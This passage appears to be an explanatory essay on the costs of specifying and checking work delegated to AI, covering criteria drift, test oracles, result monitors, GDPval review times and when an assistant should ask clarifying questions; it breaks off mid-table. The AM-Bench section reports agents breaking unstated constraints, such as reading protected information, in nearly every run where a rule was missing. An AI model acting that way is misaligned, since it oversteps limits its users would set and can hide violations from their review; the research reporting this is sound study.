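His evidence about where people do the work is mostly cases. Local experiment stations and seed companies developed hybrid corn separately for each area, because soil, rainfall and insects differed. Between 1900 and 1940, three large contract research firms mostly took on projects that required little knowledge of the client, presumably because clients kept the other projects in-house.

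When two places each hold sticky information, the work may go back and forth between them. Tyre and von Hippel studied 27 failures of machines that assemble circuit boards. The work moved between the factory and the laboratory that had designed the machines, two to three hours away by car, about twice per problem on average and up to seven times. No single fact from the factory was very hard to send. But the engineers couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had worked on the problem there, so sending everything they might need in advance would have meant describing practically the whole factory. The director with 200 preferences has the same difficulty.

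A Danish bakery went through something similar when a British food chain ordered a frozen unbaked cake for a type of social gathering that Danes don't hold. The bakery sent prototypes, and the chain baked them, tasted them and sent back comments. After five revised versions over three months, the bakery produced an acceptable cake. They reached this result without the chain having to explain the gatherings in full or the bakery having to explain baking.

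Going back and forth saves effort only if what people exchange is easier to convey than the knowledge behind it. Comments on a draft usually are. A reader can write "The second sentence is too sweet" in a few seconds, even if they would struggle to explain the taste behind that judgment.

Makers of custom chips used to build expensive prototypes from a customer's specification and revise them after the customer's tests. They later avoided this exchange by putting their knowledge of the manufacturing process into software that customers used to design the circuits themselves. The manufacturer's knowledge was worth building into software because every customer needed it, whereas each customer's requirements mattered for only one design. Von Hippel reasons that if one side's information will be useful n times and the other's only once, the incentive to make the first side's information easy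 to transfer is n times as large.

The reasoning behind S/N in the cost rule applies here to both sides of the exchange. When someone will use a criterion only once, it can make sense to have the tool produce options for the person to judge instead. The director might ask for three different openings, pick one and finish it by hand. She then delegates part of the task and keeps the part that depends on a criterion she can't state.

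Von Hippel chose his cases to fit the pattern, and his claims hold only "other things being equal", so the cases illustrate the pattern more than they prove it. But *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information* (von Hippel, 1998) reports that early empirical work did find a link between how sticky information is and where people solve problems.

### Criteria that change during grading

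The British food chain may have known from the start how its cake should taste, or it may have found out by tasting. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people work out their criteria in the second way. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. It suggests criteria, asks the developer to mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that agree best with those marks.

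Nine practitioners with experience building products on language models tried the tool. The researchers gave them 100 tweets. A model had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, along with a sentence about each. Its instructions were not to extract hashtags. Participants could change the task, and one did. They all had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks while thinking aloud.

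Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had decided that everything the model extracted must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they thought it was enough if most were. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and, unsure whether to allow it, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but the grading itself helps them define those criteria.

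Many of the participants' criteria seem to have been ones they could state but hadn't written down. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that EvalGen's suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted, and one said the tool cured their writer's block. It's easier to recognise a criterion in a list than to think of it unprompted, so a list of suggestions can reduce S. The suggestions didn't solve the whole problem, though. When participants rated whether the final checks agreed with their marks, on a scale from 1 to 7, their answers ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

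In a separate test without participants, two of the researchers marked 84 outputs from a medical task and 100 product descriptions by hand as good or bad. The team then wrote criteria for each task, such as a word limit and a ban on personal information, and EvalGen turned them into checks. The medical checks caught only a third of the outputs marked as bad. The product checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also rejected 39% of the good ones. Either the criteria left something out or the checks implemented them badly, and the published results don't show which.

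Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would change this. That is a lot to infer from nine people who spent less than an hour on somebody else's tweets. An editor who has read a thousand grant applications would probably revise their criteria less. But Shankar and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that instructors, who presumably know their subject well, often revise a grading rubric as they meet common errors.

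Criteria drift also seems to include both discovering what one wants and lowering one's standards. The participant who had to decide about "Nike" was discovering what they wanted. Those who relaxed "all" to "most" may have done the same, or they may have lowered their standards to match what the model could do. If they lowered them, p goes up without the results getting any better, and more bad results pass the check, which adds to the later loss, qL.

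### Systems that learn what nobody can state

Programmers used to need explicit rules for a task before a computer could do it, so tasks whose rules nobody could state seemed safe from automation. Economists call this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. Machine learning offers a way around it. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) explain that these systems copy actions and implicit rules inferred from data, rather than following instructions scripted in advance. An article in Communications of the ACM describes AI as having moved from tasks people know explicitly to tasks they know only tacitly.

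Driving is a good example. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that nobody could lay out as instructions. Collins made the same prediction. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Dreyfus may still have been right that nobody could write the instructions, because computers could learn to drive without them. In *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, Lowney treats the recent progress of AI as strong support for Polanyi's account of knowing.

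This objection is right that tacit criteria don't block automation in general. But learning from examples requires enough of them, and according to the Communications of the ACM article, the advances in perception came only once labelled data was plentiful. Millions of people drive to roughly the same standard, and there are enormous numbers of photographs of cats. Other readers of English partly share the director's idea of gushing, and an AI can learn that part from existing text. The rest may be visible only in a dozen old applications on her computer. She would have to choose and mark any further examples herself, which takes time.

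Some shared criteria are also hard to learn because people rarely write them down. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that neural networks could keep up with changing human knowledge. But Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that at the frontier of a science, experts share much of the relevant knowledge in conversation.

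Collins and Thorne give the example of a paper that attacked the standard method of detecting gravitational waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one physicist called it professionally done. But all the physicists Collins sent it to recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and the journal's authors mostly cited one another. Collins and Thorne consider whether someone could turn this citation pattern into a numerical index, but say it would be hard to know where to set the limit.

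That argument is more about what models have access to than about what they could learn. If the physicists recorded their conversations, or told a model which journals they ignore, some of this knowledge would become available. In Collins's terms, that part would be relational. But people who delegate a report rarely think to include what their colleagues say over lunch about which sources to trust.

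### What examples leave open

In a blog post about coding agents, Haldar writes that very few companies can describe their workflows precisely enough for an AI agent to take them over. He suggests defining a task by collecting example inputs with the ideal output for each. People then don't have to state rules, but they still have to decide what an ideal output is, and a person or a system must work out what the examples have in common.

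Polanyi noticed this problem in definitions that point at instances. They leave a gap that the learner has to bridge "by an intelligent effort", and a learner who succeeds has discovered something the teacher couldn't say.

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe everything that matters about a paragraph, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of paragraph. If the director marks 20 kinds as good or bad, the other 1,004 remain unmarked, and 2¹⁰⁰⁴ possible criteria agree with her marks. A learner has to assume something about her criterion to choose among them.

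Suppose the learner assumes she has a list of required features and accepts any paragraph that has them all. Each of the ten features is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists. She approves two paragraphs that have only four features in common: they are short, open with a fact, name the charity and avoid jargon. No other feature can be required, because at least one of the approved paragraphs lacks it. That leaves 2⁴, or 16, possible lists.

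More approved paragraphs with the same four features would not narrow down the possibilities. If she rejects one that is short, opens with a fact and names the charity but uses jargon, avoiding jargon must be one of her criteria, and only eight possibilities remain. A bad example that is nearly right can therefore be more informative than any number of similar good ones. People who save only their best work as a model for an AI leave this information out.

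The result here depends mostly on the assumption, which may be wrong. If the director accepts jargon when the funder is a hospital, no fixed list of features is correct. No one could learn this from her marks unless one of them concerns a hospital.

Two of Shankar's participants wanted to exclude hashtags, and EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag symbol in the output. One was happy for the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" as long as it dropped the symbol, so the check matched that person's marks. The other didn't want the model to extract "Nike" at all, but the check passed it because the symbol was gone. Tweets without hashtags could not have revealed this difference.

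Marks can also be misleading. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A learner that treats those marks as accurate will learn a criterion the person has already given up. To prevent this, people have to review their old examples whenever their criteria change, and several participants did go back to change their grades.

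## Checking results instead of specifying them

The charity director can choose among several drafts instead of refining her instructions, because she can reject a gushing paragraph in seconds. The same approach would work badly for a 40-page budget, where finding one wrong figure could take as long as preparing the budget.

Approximate computing has a similar problem once a program is in use. Tests on sample inputs don't reveal how the program will handle an unusual input. Developers can add a *monitor*, which is code that checks results while the program runs, but the monitor uses time and energy too.

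### When checking uses up the savings

Ringenburg, Sampson and colleagues explain in *Monitoring and Debugging the Quality of Results in Approximate Programs* why a monitor can't save energy by running the exact program as well and comparing the two results. If the approximate program uses 70% of the exact program's energy, running both uses 170%, whereas running only the exact program uses 100% and gives a perfect result. Monitoring is worthwhile only if it uses less energy than the approximation saves, which in this example is 30% of the exact program's energy.

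Pejović (2019), in *Towards Approximate Mobile Computing*, considers this a widespread difficulty, because one can usually evaluate an approximate result only by comparing it with the accurate one. He mentions a technique for images that checks small representative pieces instead, but warns that it may not work in other domains.

Running both versions can cause other problems. If the code adds a payment to an account, running it twice adds the payment twice unless the monitor undoes the first run. The comparison can also be misleading. Viewers may prefer a video whose neighbouring frames are all distorted in the same way to one with smaller distortions that vary between frames and make the picture jitter. A monitor that measures each frame's distance from the exact frame would rate the jittery video as better.

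### Cheaper monitors

*Precise sampling* still compares approximate results with exact ones, but only for a random subset. The developer supplies a function that compares two results and chooses how often to run it. The code being checked must be safe to run twice. The comparisons give a statistical estimate of the average error or the share of bad results.

Checking a sample of results can't limit the worst error. If a program checks 1% of its results and only one result is terrible, there is a 99% chance that the monitor will miss it. With 100 terrible results, the chance of finding at least one rises to 63%, and with about 300 it reaches 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect that a program has become unreliable, but it will probably miss a rare, severe error.

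Online services can check answer quality by sampling live requests. A search engine may return an answer before its slowest servers have responded. *Measuring and Managing Answer Quality for Online Data-Intensive Services* (Kelley, Stewart and colleagues, 2015) describes Ubora, a system that picks some queries at random, returns the quick answer, and then works out what the answer would have been if the service had waited. To save work, it reuses the data the servers sent for the quick answer. Normal queries slowed down by less than 7%.

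A simpler monitor would count how often servers respond too late, which takes almost no work, but late data doesn't always change the answer. Kelley and colleagues used both measures to decide when an overloaded service should turn away low-priority queries. With Ubora, the service handled 37% more of those queries while giving equally good answers to the important ones. Counting late responses raised too many false alarms, so Ubora's extra work was worthwhile.

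*Verification functions* check every result without computing the exact one. The developer has to find a property that is much quicker to check than the result is to compute. A function might compare the output with the input, compare it with earlier outputs, or only check that it makes sense by itself, for example that a set of probabilities adds up to 1. The guarantee depends entirely on the property. A function that only checks the sum would accept probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 even if the correct ones were 0.9 and 0.1.

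*Fuzzy memoization* predicts each result from earlier results with similar inputs, and raises an alarm if the actual result is too far from the prediction. Suppose an input of 100 gave 140 and an input of 120 gave 160. The monitor would predict 150 for an input of 110. If the permitted difference is 60, a result of 190 passes and a result of 230 doesn't. (The inputs and outputs are invented, but Ringenburg and colleagues used a limit of 60 in a program that finds edges in images, because it worked well in their trials.)

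This method needs no theory of what a correct result looks like, but it relies on similar inputs usually producing similar outputs. It works badly where the output jumps suddenly, or early in a run, when there are few earlier results to compare with. Bad results can also get into the monitor's records and make later predictions less accurate. Ringenburg and colleagues therefore recommend running the exact code occasionally to supply reliable examples.

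### What the monitors caught

Ringenburg and colleagues tested eight combinations of program and monitor, using the simulated error-prone hardware from the EnerJ experiments.

| Program | What the monitor checks | Share of instructions spent checking | Errors caught | Energy savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray tracer (draws a 3D scene) | A random 1% of pixels against the exact code | 14.7% | About 1% | 44% |
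| Asteroids (a game) | Whether objects moved impossibly far | 35.3% | 55% | 57% |
| Asteroids | Whether positions and speeds are within limits | 25.9% | 8% | 55% |
| Triangle intersection | Whether triangles that supposedly intersect are far apart | 4.2% | 48% | 78% |
| Edge finding | Distance from a predicted value | 6.8% | 87% | 49% |
| Fourier transform (splits a signal into frequencies) | Whether values are within the possible range | 6.5% | 100% | 64% |
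| Fourier transform | Distance from a predicted value | 7.7% | 90% | 69% |
| Blackscholes | Whether prices are within the possible range | 3.3% | 66% | 44% |

They report that the monitors typically prevent 50–100% of errors while keeping 44–78% of the energy savings. The 50% lower bound is a little high, since the triangle monitor caught 48% of errors and one of the Asteroids monitors caught only 8%. That Asteroids monitor checks whether an asteroid is on the screen and moving at a permitted speed, so an asteroid that suddenly jumps to another part of the screen can pass.

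The better Asteroids monitor compares positions over time, but this took so much work that the game used 21.5% more energy than the exact version while the monitor was on. The game still saved energy overall because the monitor ran only until it found a suitable energy setting. Someone who stopped playing before then would have used less energy with the exact game.

The ray tracer's monitor was useful despite its 1% figure because it only had to estimate how many pixels were bad, not find every one. A second version of the program used that estimate to adjust the amount of approximation, which cut the error rate from 8.6% to 4.6% and used slightly less energy.

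False alarms matter as well. In the edge-finding program, 0.66% of pixels were wrong, and the monitor also flagged 2.5% of pixels that were fine. Out of 10,000 pixels, it would catch about 57 of the 66 bad ones and raise about 250 false alarms. The program recomputes all 307 flagged pixels exactly, which is only about 3% of the work. But a person who needed a minute to check each flag would take about five hours to find 57 errors.

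The researchers reduced the triangle monitor's false alarms by dropping one of its rules. That rule flagged triangles that were close together but that the program reported as not intersecting, and many of those reports were correct. The remaining rule raised false alarms in only 0.2% of cases, but it can't catch an intersection that the program missed.

### When the reference output is not the best answer

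For canneal, the chip-routing program, Ringenburg and colleagues decided not to use a monitor. They had scored each approximate run by how much its route length differed from the exact program's, and used a debugging tool to find which operations caused the differences. Nearly all the differences came from errors in the code that generates random numbers.

Canneal searches for a good layout by trying random changes, so an error in a random number mostly makes it try a different change. The program then produces a different layout, and several of these layouts were better than the exact program's. If the exact program finds a layout with a total length of 1,000 and the approximate one finds a layout with a total length of 980, a metric that measures only the size of the difference records the 2% improvement as a 2% error.

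A reference output is not always a standard of quality. A person who checks an AI's report against the one they would have written can reject a better report because it is different.

### Checking without a reference output

Software testers often have no reference output. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one is the *test-oracle problem*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe it as a bottleneck. Computers can generate millions of test inputs, but somebody still has to decide whether each output is right. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called some programs "non-testable" because people had written them "to determine the answer in the first place".

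Barr and colleagues call a check, or oracle, *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. Soundness alone doesn't make a check useful, since a check that rejects everything is sound. The range check on option prices raised no false alarms, so it was complete in that test, but it missed a third of the errors, so it was not sound.

One substitute for a reference is a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program written independently by another team for the same task. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and if they agree, both are probably right unless the teams made the same mistake. Suppose each program is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 1% of the time, but if both teams misread the same sentence in the instructions, agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Asking two AI models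 the same question carries the same risk, since they may have learned the same error from similar data. The method also requires outputs that can be compared directly, which rules out most reports.

Another substitute is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that connects the outputs for different inputs. Someone testing a program that computes eˣ may not know the value of e to the power 0.3, but they do know that

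e^0.3 × e^(−0.3) = 1

If the program's outputs for x and −x don't multiply to 1, apart from rounding, the program has an error. But a program that computes 2ˣ by mistake would also pass, because the relation holds for any base. Testers have used the same idea on search engines, where a search for pages about cats or dogs shouldn't find fewer pages than a search for cats alone. Someone could test an AI's summary of a contract by rearranging the clauses and asking for another summary. If the two summaries list different deadlines, at least one is wrong, but summaries that match may both have missed the same deadline.

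When none of these methods is good enough, a person has to act as the oracle. Barr and colleagues call the effort this takes the *human oracle cost*, which corresponds to C when a person does the checking. The effort depends partly on how the material looks. In one study they describe, testers judged outputs faster and more accurately when the test inputs looked like real words instead of random characters. People also make mistakes as oracles. In another study, reviewers misclassified half of the incorrect rules that a tool had inferred from the behaviour of Java programs.

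### Is checking easier than doing?

Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. People who couldn't build a smartphone can tell which of two is better. Fans can see who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level. A reviewer spends hours on a scientific paper that took months to write. If this holds for most work, people can supervise AI systems on tasks they couldn't do themselves.

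Leike also appealed to computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Ringenburg and colleagues give one such problem, 3-SAT, as an example of when a verification function works well. The task is to set each variable in a formula to "true" or "false" so that every clause is satisfied, where each clause involves three variables. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion, but checking one combination against a formula with 200 clauses takes at most 600 lookups.

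John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued the same year that verification is not easier than generation in general. NP is a misleading source of intuition because a problem only belongs to it if its solutions are easy to check. For other problems, generating a solution can be easier than checking one. A beginning programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Even for 3-SAT, nobody knows a quick way to verify, for every formula, a claim that no combination of variable values works.

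But the person who wrote the program can often explain why it stops. If it counts down from ten to zero, one sentence is enough. A checker who accepts only programs that come with a simple explanation avoids Turing's problem, but rejects some programs that would have stopped. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the check is sound but incomplete. For delegated work, this seems the best reply to Wentworth's argument, because people can ask for evidence along with the result. Asking for evidence doesn't help when the explanation is as hard to check as the work.

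Checking a result is sometimes much faster than doing the task and sometimes nearly as slow, even within one task. Suppose an AI summarises a 200-page report that would take a person five hours to read and one hour to summarise. If the summary makes 30 statements and gives a page number for each, someone could check them at two minutes each, which takes one hour instead of six. But this shows only whether the statements are accurate. To find out whether the summary leaves out something important, they may have to read the whole report, which takes nearly as long as doing the task.

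Similarly, a phone buyer can easily compare two cameras in the shop, but no inspection there will reveal that one of the batteries will fail after a year. Checking tends to be easier when the faults are visible in the result, and harder when they are omissions or only appear later. Leike may well be right about most tasks and Wentworth about the general claim. Someone deciding whether to delegate needs the comparison for their particular task, including the faults they must catch.

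### The cost of review in GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured both the doing and the checking of office work. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the requests, and other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

For the 220 tasks in the main comparison, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and an expert needed 109 minutes to review it, about 27% as long. This supports Leike's side for these tasks, but nearly two hours is still a long time to spend checking.

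Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that these figures cover only the model's running time and fees. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

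M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time (the report's C), H is the time a professional needs (the report's D), and w is the *win rate*, the probability that the model's work beats the professional's. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone.

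If the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 this is about 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup without review | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

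GPT-4o was the fastest model, but using it made the expert slower, because reviewing its many failures took more time than its successes saved. Both methods break even when w equals (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. Below that, each retry adds more time on average than it saves.

These models are now old. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, won or tied 84.9% of the comparisons. If the other times stayed the same and ties count as good enough, trying the model once would make an expert about 2.3 times as fast, and trying it repeatedly about 3 times. A model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. As models improve, speeding up the review becomes worth more than raising the win rate further.

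The model can do some of the checking itself. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote one general set of instructions that told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. This removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised the win rate by about five percentage points. At 404 minutes per task, that gain saves about 20 minutes of expected rework per task, and the instructions work for any task. The researchers also built an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts, but they still recommend human graders.

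### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's requests are precise and contain the full context, and each task went through about five human reviews. One try with GPT-5 saves 44 minutes, so an expert who spends longer than that on the request loses time. When the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, for which a good request would probably take the most work.

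The figure for repeated tries assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that GPT-5 always succeeds on 39% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The average win rate is the same, but a second try never helps. An expert who tries the model twice before taking over would then need about 429 minutes, longer than doing the task alone. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that experts can also improve their request after a failure and get faster at reviewing, which would reduce the time.

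The win rate is also a demanding standard. Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost and most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated only about 29% of these results bad or catastrophic. If the expert rejects only those, the chance of rejection falls from 61% to about 18%, and trying GPT-5 once becomes about 2.2 times as fast as working alone. Lowering the standard from "better than a professional" to "fit for use" saves about as much time as switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

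But the formula assumes that the reviewer never accepts a bad result. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, which is about 1.8% of all tasks. Suppose reviewers miss one in five of these, and each missed one takes 200 hours to fix. That adds an average of 44 minutes per task, which cancels the whole saving from one try. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

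OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that businesses' use of the company's most capable models grew faster where GDPval gains were larger. The correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With only 19 data points, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. One might also expect it if the time people spend on requests and reviews matters as well as the quality of the work, but the correlation can't show that this is the reason.

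The 109 minutes may not be a good estimate of how long ordinary checking takes either. The graders had to read a request and files they hadn't seen before, which someone checking their own request could skip. But they could also compare the model's work with a professional's, which makes it easier to notice, for example, that a report lacks a table. Someone who delegates a task for real doesn't have a professional's version to compare.

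## Letting an AI infer the criterion or ask for it

GPT-5 did worse on GDPval's tasks when the researchers shortened the requests, but an experienced colleague might have coped with the short versions. Colleagues know what a budget usually looks like, ask about anything unclear, and remember what went wrong last time. If an AI can do the same, a person may need only a minute to convey a criterion that would take an hour to state in full. This possibility is the best reply to the idea that delegation fails when the criterion takes too long to state. An AI could fill the gaps by following general conventions, asking questions, learning from a person's choices, or using what it has stored about earlier work.

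### Conventions that come built in

The built-in metric that Ben Khadra mentions for image compression is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values from 0 to 255, it is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the compressed ones. An MSE of 65 gives about 30 decibels, and smaller errors give higher scores. Users get this metric for free, but they get the same one for a holiday photograph and a scanned invoice.

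Language models don't seem limited to a single domain, because they have learned the conventions of thousands of domains from text. For example, a user doesn't have to tell a model that meeting minutes list who attended.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how much such conventions cover. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from existing prompts, lists of possible failures, and mistakes models had made. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, and a script or another model checked the output against the requirements.

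Models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when it was left unstated. But in 41.1% of cases, they still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did this for 70.7% of requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but for only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. Conventions cover what nearly every reader wants, but they help less with requirements that matter only in certain situations.

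Developers don't seem to know which requirements they can leave out. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts even when the prompt omitted them, so developers may have spent much of their effort writing instructions that made no difference.

Defaults can also change. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across all the updates Yang and colleagues studied, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated ones. Someone who wants one travel plan can read it and say what's wrong with it, but a developer who uses the same prompt for thousands of customers has to keep testing requirements the prompt doesn't mention, so some of the time saved on S goes to C.

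Stating every requirement in one prompt made models more likely to miss each one. Models met 98.7% of requirements that a prompt stated singly. When a prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3, a smaller model, met 79.7%. If failures were independent, the chance of meeting all 19 would be about 78% at the single-requirement rate and under 5% at GPT-4o's lower rate. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also neglected others that had no obvious conflict.

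Yang and colleagues then had a program search for the best subset of requirements to state. For Llama 3.3, the search roughly halved prompt length and raised the average rate of meeting requirements, stated or not, by 3.8 points. It dropped 77% of the format requirements, which the model mostly followed anyway. However, the search needed an automatic check for every requirement, including the ones it dropped. Somebody had already identified them all, so the prompt got shorter without S falling much.

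These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. That would make a long statement more effective, but somebody would still have to write it.

### When a question is worth its cost

An AI that can't guess a requirement can ask about it, which takes some of the person's time. Decision theorists compare that cost with the *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from knowing the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language models. Let b(θ) be the probability the AI gives to each possible intention θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if that is what the person wants. Acting now is worth

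V(b) = max Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a), taking the best available action a

and the gain from a question is

Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where P(y) is the probability of answer y and b_y is what the AI would believe after hearing it. The AI should ask if the gain exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose the charity director asks for a one-page summary of the year without saying whether it is for her trustees or a funder. The AI thinks there is a 70% chance it is for the trustees. The right version saves her 30 minutes and the wrong one saves nothing. Writing for the trustees without asking saves her 0.7 × 30 = 21 minutes on average, while asking first saves her 30, minus the one minute she needs to answer. Asking therefore saves her 8 more minutes on average.

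With two options and a reliable answer, the gain from asking is the chance that the AI's best guess is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. If the AI were 98% sure and a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes, asking would be worth only 36 seconds. But if sending the wrong version would reveal a staff dispute to a funder and take ten hours to put right, asking would be worth 12 minutes at the same level of confidence. An AI that asked only when its confidence fell below 90% wouldn't ask in either case.

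The question is also worth less if the director isn't sure of the answer. If her answer is right 80% of the time, following it is worth 24 minutes, so the gain from asking falls from 9 minutes to 3. If she can only guess, the gain is zero. Asking therefore helps little when she hasn't formed a criterion yet, unless the AI shows her something to react to.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using a language model to estimate the probabilities. In 18 of 20 settings, it matched or beat simpler rules that they had tuned for each setting. In a game that mixed animals and diseases, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best rival when the penalty for asking was moderate. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule shouldn't do worse on average than never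 asking, so the model's estimates were probably off. Dong and colleagues found them less reliable for diseases than for animals.

### Acting first and taking corrections

Correcting occasional mistakes can take less time than answering a question every time. If the director could spot the wrong summary and say so in three minutes, acting first would take an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 minutes of her time, slightly less than the one minute she would spend answering the question.

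*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes this comparison. In tests on ambiguous questions, it asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The total rose with every other method tested.

More reasoning didn't have the same effect. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of an ordinary agent based on GPT-5.4-mini, it asked very few questions. They suggest that it used the extra computation to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. Someone who chooses a higher reasoning setting may therefore get a more polished answer that is still based on a wrong guess about what they wanted.

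They also tested the assistant on cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. More than 40% still went unmet, even though the simulated users knew their preferences and the assistant could question them almost freely. The assistant ran on a 2024 model, so a current one might do better.

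### When the missing part is a rule

In *AM-Bench* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues tested what agents do when a request leaves out different kinds of information. They adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and transcribing audio. For each task, they wrote a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context (facts such as which file to use) or a constraint (a limit on what the agent may do) was ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's tools and instructions, in 20,160 runs.

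| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| A clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Any stated goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| A clear constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
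| The relevant constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the goal was missing, agents asked about it in almost a third of the runs. When a constraint was missing, they asked in about one run in 20. They finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but broke a rule every time they finished. This makes sense in terms of the value of information. An agent without a goal can hardly proceed, but an agent that doesn't know about a rule has no reason to suspect one exists, so asking about it seems worthless.

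Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, which partly explains the low completion rates. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that included a question with the average result for the complete version of the task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness, not just the model. Agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

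The zero is partly a result of the design, because the researchers gave the agents tools that could open protected information and counted using them as a violation even when the request hadn't forbidden it. In ordinary work, many unstated rules never come into play. But when an agent breaks one, checking the result may not reveal the violation. On a task about access logs, one model produced twelve byte-for-byte identical reports, although it had broken a constraint in five of the twelve runs. Correcting the agent afterwards wouldn't help much either if it had already read a password.

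### Questions from coding agents

The clearest measurements of how much a user's answers help come from software, where tests can decide whether the result works. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed information from bug reports and let a model ask one round of questions before a coding agent started work. A simulated user answered from the full report.

| Information available | Faults fixed | Average number of questions |
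|---|---|---|
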